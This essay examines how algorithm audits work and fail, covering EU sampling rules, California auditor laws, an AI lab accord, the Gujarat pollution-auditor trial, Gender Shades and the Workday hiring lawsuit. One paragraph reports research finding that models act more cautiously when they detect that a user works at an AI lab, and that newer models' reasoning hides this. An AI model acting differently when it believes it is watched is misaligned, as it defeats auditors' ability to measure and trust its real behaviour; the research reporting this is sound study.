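The regulation leaves the sample size to the auditor, who must choose a representative sample without interference from the platform and justify its size and the sampling method in the report. The auditor must also consider changes to the service during the year, personalisation, and groups such as minors and minorities. The preamble suggests that the auditor could identify the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

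The auditor must also state a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would reasonably affect the conclusions. The threshold can be a number or a description in words.

To decide how much checking is enough, the auditor considers three risks. Inherent risk is the risk that a service of this kind breaks the rule. Control risk is the risk that the platform's own checks fail to catch the problem. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it too. The regulation gives no formula for combining them, but financial auditors often use

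audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Suppose a platform has to explain to users why it removed their posts, and the auditor checks a random sample of removals. The auditor puts the inherent risk at 60% and the control risk at 50%, and wants an audit risk of at most 5%. The detection risk can then be as high as

0.05 / (0.6 × 0.5) = 16.7%.

If the auditor considers missing explanations material once they reach 5% of removals, the sample must be large enough that a platform with that rate would pass at most 16.7% of the time:

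0.95^n ≤ 0.167, so n = 35.

The auditor can therefore accept the platform after checking 35 removals and finding an explanation for every one. An auditor who gave the platform no credit for its controls or its type of service would set both of those risks at 100%, and would need 59. A stricter materiality threshold raises both numbers:

| Auditor's assumptions | Problem is material at 5% | Problem is material at 1% |
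|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk 60%, control risk 50% | 35 removals | 179 removals |
| Both risks 100% | 59 removals | 299 removals |

Two competent auditors could therefore follow the same regulation and choose sample sizes that differ by a factor of eight. Because they must justify their samples, readers can see which assumptions they used. But the 60% and 50% are judgements, and an auditor who wanted a small sample could choose percentages that produce one.

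### What follows a platform audit

The Digital Services Act gives a platform one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The platform can adopt them, or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report three months after the audit is complete, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

The Commission can use a negative audit opinion as evidence, but must establish the violation itself before imposing a fine. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check mark, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data. It had opened the case in 2023, before any platform had published an audit under the Act, so the fine does not show that the audits influence enforcement.

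Article 40 of the Act also lets researchers vetted by national regulators obtain a platform's non-public data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. These researchers choose their own questions, whereas an auditor under Article 37 checks whether the platform has met a list of obligations. The Delegated Regulation lets auditors draw on what vetted researchers publish.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

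The AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Before selling the résumé screener in the EU, the vendor would have to check its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, then sign a declaration that the screener complies. No outside assessor has to confirm this. The Act does require an outside assessor, called a notified body, for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

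Self-assessment is cheaper, and the vendor knows the screener best. But it also lets the vendor, which has a commercial interest in the result, decide whether the evidence is good enough. National authorities can later inspect the documents and, in some circumstances, the source code.

Even where no outside auditor is involved, the EU AI Act regulates the evidence a vendor must produce. Article 9 requires vendors to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, so a vendor can't look at the results and then choose a threshold that its system meets. Article 10 requires data to be suitably representative and examined for possible bias. But the Act doesn't specify an impact ratio, a maximum gap or a sample size. One vendor could test for demographic parity and another for equal opportunity, and they might reach different verdicts on the same system.

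After the sale, the vendor has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the vendor planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Monitoring could reveal a disparity that the first test missed, if the employers that use the vendor's screener give it data on applicants' groups.

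These duties were to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so nobody can yet judge from experience whether self-assessment finds biased screeners.

### California regulates auditors before requiring audits

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both bills on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither requires anyone to undergo an audit. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that developers and users of AI systems don't have to. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

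Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must disclose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

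Earlier versions of SB 813 were stronger. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one draft would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its system, unless the injured person showed otherwise. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also given them legal protection based on tests of uncertain quality. A later version proposed a state commission to write standards, but amendments of 24 August removed the commission and the state's task of developing minimum standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed these amendments but still considered a framework specific to California premature.

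The definition of an audit also became narrower. According to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version covered audits of whether an AI system complies with state law. In the final version, a covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for compliance. An auditor of the screener could therefore check whether the vendor has a procedure for testing bias, without measuring the screener's impact ratio.

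The companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the agency to open a public registry of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The registry will list the standards each auditor uses and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, except for trade secrets.

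The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. An auditor that breaks California's rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the state's attorney general. The law doesn't penalize a company whose system performs badly.

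There is a case for registering auditors before anyone needs them. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards infrastructure for future audit requirements. New York instead required audits first, without setting standards for test data, and some auditors used random scores. But California has also postponed deciding what an auditor has to show, which is the hardest question.

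### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It involves four layers of controls, including independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The signatories call the accord "morally binding", which means breaking it carries no legal penalty.

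In December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. An independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by the January deadline to review compliance.

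Awkwardly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the published deadlines is for a public report either. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, without outsiders learning anything about its models.

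The accord has some force because the companies made their promises in public, with dates that reporters can check, and bad publicity is a consequence in Bovens's sense. Congress may also turn the commitments into law. But the government's publications so far do not specify what evidence an auditor must collect.

### Should the law fix the numbers?

None of these texts specifies how many cases an auditor must examine. The Delegated Regulation comes closest to specifying how to choose them, by requiring a representative sample, though not a random one. Both European laws require someone to decide what error is tolerable. The auditor does this under the Digital Services Act by stating a materiality threshold, and the vendor usually does it under the AI Act. California relies on industry standards that may not exist yet. New York specifies which statistic to calculate but not how precise it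 must be.

Fixed numbers would make audits comparable and convenient samples harder to choose. The audited company usually pays the auditor, and a small sample is cheaper and less likely to reveal a problem. Regulators with few statisticians could also check a report against the minimum without assessing the auditor's reasoning. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce warned legislators that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits. The Chamber used this as an argument against AB 1405, but it is an equally good reason to write the standards.

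The argument for leaving sample size to auditors' judgement is that the right number depends on the question. About 390 applicants per group are enough to detect the screener's 10-point gap, but showing that a chatbot fails less than once in a million replies takes 3 million tests without a failure. Confirming that a platform published its annual report on time takes a single check. A legal minimum of 1,000 cases would be more than some of these questions need and far too few for others. Auditors might also treat the minimum as sufficient.

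A precise estimate can still be wrong if the measurement behind it is poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If an automated judge misses half of a chatbot's harmful replies, a rule about sample size will make the result look more certain than it is.

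A better rule would set the required precision and use it to determine the sample size. A regulator could require hiring audits to measure the gap between two groups to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. When selection rates are near 50%, that takes about 770 applicants per group. The same margin would be too wide for an employer that recommends only 5% of applicants. About 150 applicants per group would satisfy the rule, but the margin would be as large as the selection rate itself. The regulator would therefore need to set different margins for different kinds of decision and let auditors depart from them if they published their reasons.

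Small employers might never collect that much data, so a fixed standard of precision would have to let auditors report that the evidence is inconclusive, as the Delegated Regulation already does.

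## Who audits, who pays and what follows a bad result

A rule about sample size achieves little if the auditor doesn't report the results honestly. The audited company chooses and pays its auditor in New York, under the Digital Services Act and under the White House Accord, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose a client. The clearest evidence on whether this distorts audits comes from factories in India.

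### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in Gujarat that changed how auditors of industrial plants got work and were paid. Plants with high pollution potential already had to send the state regulator an audit every year, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate if caught filing inaccurate reports.

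But each plant hired its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

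The trial covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, the arrangement changed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

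Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new one reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with assigned auditors, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

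The trial can't show which of the four changes produced its results. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it.

### How much of this carries over to software

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest is much the same in software audits, but rechecking the auditor's work should be easier. A pollution reading taken ten days later can differ even if the first was accurate, whereas a second auditor who recalculates the screener's selection rates from the same records should get exactly the same figures. If a regulator rechecked each hiring audit with a probability of 20%, an auditor who falsified ten of them would have an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked.

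A recheck of this kind would catch invented numbers but not a misleading method. If the first auditor pooled applicants from many employers and got an impact ratio of 0.994, the second, using the same method, would also get 0.994. Gujarat's auditors had little choice of method because the law specified the pollutants and the limits.

An honest report also mattered to the plants because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. New York's audit law sets no pass mark, so random assignment and a central fund might give the city an accurate record of disparities that employers still wouldn't have to correct. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial, but far fewer may be able to audit the largest AI models.

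### Independence, access and legal protection

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues found similar problems in other industries. Vehicle owners are less likely to return to an emissions tester that fails their car. Supply-chain auditors are more lenient with suppliers they have inspected before, and financial auditors tend to do worse work for clients who might buy other services from them. When the audited company also sets the scope and faces few obligations afterwards, a "third-party" audit may be no different in practice from an internal one.

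One proposal is for a regulator or an accreditation body to choose the auditor, or for a central fund to pay. Another is an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron. The board could discipline auditors, stop them selling other services to the companies they audit, and decide whether companies must change auditors regularly. The evidence on regular changes is mixed. A new auditor has fewer loyalties but may take a long time to understand a large platform's data.

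Accreditation is a common safeguard. Every surveyed scheme in which the audited party chooses and pays a third-party auditor requires the auditor to have some official recognition. Accreditation can show that auditors know how to measure something, but it doesn't give them a reason to report what they find. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and nearly a third of their audits still falsely reported compliance.

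Auditors in other industries also have guaranteed access to confidential records, while AI auditors often see only what the company allows. HireVue, which sells automated interviewing software, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documents for just one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Pymetrics, the vendor whose records later showed disparities in particular positions, helped frame the questions for its own audit.

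Uninvited auditors also face legal threats. Researchers at New York University who studied Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society organisations. Raji and colleagues include legal immunity among the protections an audit scheme can offer. Immunity for anyone who claims to be auditing would also protect people who collect data for worse reasons, so a workable law would probably grant it only to auditors who register or follow a code of conduct.

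These proposals mostly concern the auditor, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, focuses more on what the auditor examines. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), it warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, a problem that better pay for auditors would not fix.

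### The auditing industry's case

Auditing firms want clearer rules too. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the White House Accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent reviews of auditors' work, and reports that state what the auditor left out. Readers should know, for instance, whether a firm helped design the safeguards it is judging.

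Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring Schellman customers and keep out some competitors. The proposals are sensible anyway, but a developer could satisfy all of them and still choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

### Whether auditors can keep up with current models

Calculating the screener's selection rates takes ordinary statistical skill. Auditing a leading AI model is much harder. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that no standard defines a rigorous audit of one. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. He adds that auditors mainly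 need access to the company's staff, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. He would let Anthropic redact proprietary or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The arrangement would improve evaluators' access but might weaken their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", since evaluators who share an office and a social life with the staff may find it hard to criticise them.

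Models may also behave differently when they are being audited. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. The models tended to answer more cautiously when they identified the user as someone who worked at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have identified the user. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems.

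Auditors can check specific claims about the largest models, but they probably can't yet give a reliable overall verdict. A law requiring such a verdict would mostly create demand for reports whose reliability nobody could judge.

### What happened after a public audit

Gender Shades, the 2018 test of commercial face-classification software, named three companies whose products did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested those products in August 2018 on the same photographs and added products from two more companies.

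| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it named had released new versions. All three did better in the retest than Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Those two still had error rates above 20%, so general progress in the industry is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

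The comparison has several limits. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's error rates earlier, so those companies might have been improving too. Five companies are a small sample, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. The named companies also knew how the auditors had tested them, so they could have improved more on those photographs than on other faces. The results are good evidence that publicity can prompt a correction, but they can't show how large the effect is or whether it would occur in other industries.

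Facebook, now called Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors' final report, made public in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* concludes that damage to a company's reputation is not enough to force reform.

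The results may have differed because an error rate is a single number that customers can compare across suppliers and engineers can lower without changing the business. The civil rights auditors, by contrast, had criticised decisions about political speech. Facebook's leaders disagreed with them about those decisions, and customers had no comparable figure from a competitor. The screener's impact ratio is more like an error rate, as long as buyers can see other vendors' ratios.

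### From a finding to a remedy

Suppose an auditor finds that the screener unlawfully disadvantages group B. A rejected applicant could benefit in several ways, most of which depend on someone else acting.

| Route | Who has to act | What a rejected applicant may get |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The auditor or the employer | Evidence to use elsewhere |
| Correction | The vendor | A fairer chance next time |
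| Suspension | The employer, a regulator or a court | Protection from the screener in later applications |
| Regulatory penalty | A government agency | Often nothing directly, though a fine may deter other employers |
| Private lawsuit | The applicant, usually with a lawyer | Compensation or a court order |
| Individual appeal | The applicant and a human reviewer | A new decision on the same application |

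Correcting the screener is the quickest remedy if the vendor cooperates, but it doesn't help people already turned away. A regulator can apply more pressure. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the European Commission can fine platforms heavily. New York imposes fines for a missing audit or notice, but not for a bad result.

Only an appeal directly addresses the applicant's own case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) gives people the right to contest some fully automated decisions and have a person review them. New York's audit law gives applicants no such right.

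Appeals are also badly suited to the kind of bias that audits find. In the running example, the screener rejected 600 people from group B, and 100 of them would have had an interview if it had selected both groups at the same rate. The audit can't identify those 100. Each of the 600 rejections may look reasonable to a reviewer who sees one file at a time, and most applicants won't know they have grounds to appeal. To correct the disparity, an employer would have to review all 600 applications without waiting for complaints.

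### Whether the vendor or the employer answers

When a company buys the software it uses, it isn't obvious whom to sue. The leading US case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m.

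In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let disparate-impact claims proceed against the software vendor Workday. These claims concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Workday had argued that US discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin noted that federal law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday. She reasoned that employers can't escape liability by handing their traditional functions to somebody else. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and the claim that it intended to discriminate.

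The Workday ruling was on a motion to dismiss, when a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) overstates the ruling by reporting that the judge ruled Workday can be treated as an employer. The court has not decided whether Workday was anyone's agent or whether its software discriminated.

In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. She found that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring wider claims as a class action.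 They now allege harm to Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Workday opposed the class action on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that a court could only judge job by job whether it acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of the 15,000. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

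Two of Workday's points concern evidence that an audit could have supplied. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over do not include it. Nobody can calculate a selection rate for a group that the records don't identify, and New York's audits have the same problem with applicants whose race is unknown.

Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These reports could look the same even if a feature had a large effect. If it raised an applicant's chance of rejection from 90% to 95%, it would halve the chance of success, but most applicants would report a rejection either way. Comparing selection rates by age, with the feature on and off, would be far more informative.

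Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, told Dunham that the hiring firm faces the legal risk, but added that it probably depends on the vendor. There is a good argument for holding both the vendor and the employer responsible. The vendor knows how it built the screener, and the employer knows which settings it chose and whom it interviewed. If only one could be liable, the other would have little reason to keep or share its evidence. The agency theory would allow both to be held liable, because an employer remains liable for the hiring it delegates.

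### When an audit protects the company

The main objection to algorithm audits is that a weak one can be worse than none. The German Marshall Fund describes audit-washing as false assurance that lets a company take credit without doing the work. An employer may be cautious about buying a screener if it knows nobody has tested it, but Dunham observes that many employers ask no further questions once the vendor produces a passing report. The report may also help the vendor in court, as certification would have under an early draft of California's SB 813.

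US authorities often require companies that settle privacy cases to obtain outside assessments, which check a company against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period covered, including in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping laws.

A company can also advertise credentials that don't measure its product. In June 2025, Workday announced two third-party accreditations for its "commitment to developing AI responsibly and transparently" (Fortune, 2025). They may reflect careful work, but an applicant over 40 can't learn from a commitment how often the software recommended people that age.

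Defenders of audits can reply that without them the public would have only the company's word, and that bad audits can improve. In Gujarat, a corrupt audit system became fairly honest within two years, with many of the same auditors. Readers can also find the flaws in weak audits if the audits include enough data, as New York's did.

This reply is convincing only where somebody reforms the system. Gujarat's old rules had been in force since 1996, and all sides knew the reports were unreliable. On balance, a weak audit probably does some good if it makes raw figures public, but is likely to do harm if it keeps them private and gives the company legal protection or a pass certificate.

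An outsider can tell a serious audit from a cosmetic one partly by its terms. In a serious audit, the company doesn't choose the test cases, it can fail the standard, someone else can repeat the calculation, and somebody must act on a bad result. The Facebook audit had critical auditors, but nobody was obliged to act on a bad result.

Comparing the results of many audits can also help reveal false reporting. In Gujarat, auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. A regulator with a public register of hiring audits could look for the same pattern around the four-fifths threshold. If an auditor reported many impact ratios of 0.81 or 0.82 but hardly any of 0.78 or 0.79, the regulator would have good reason to recheck that auditor's work first.
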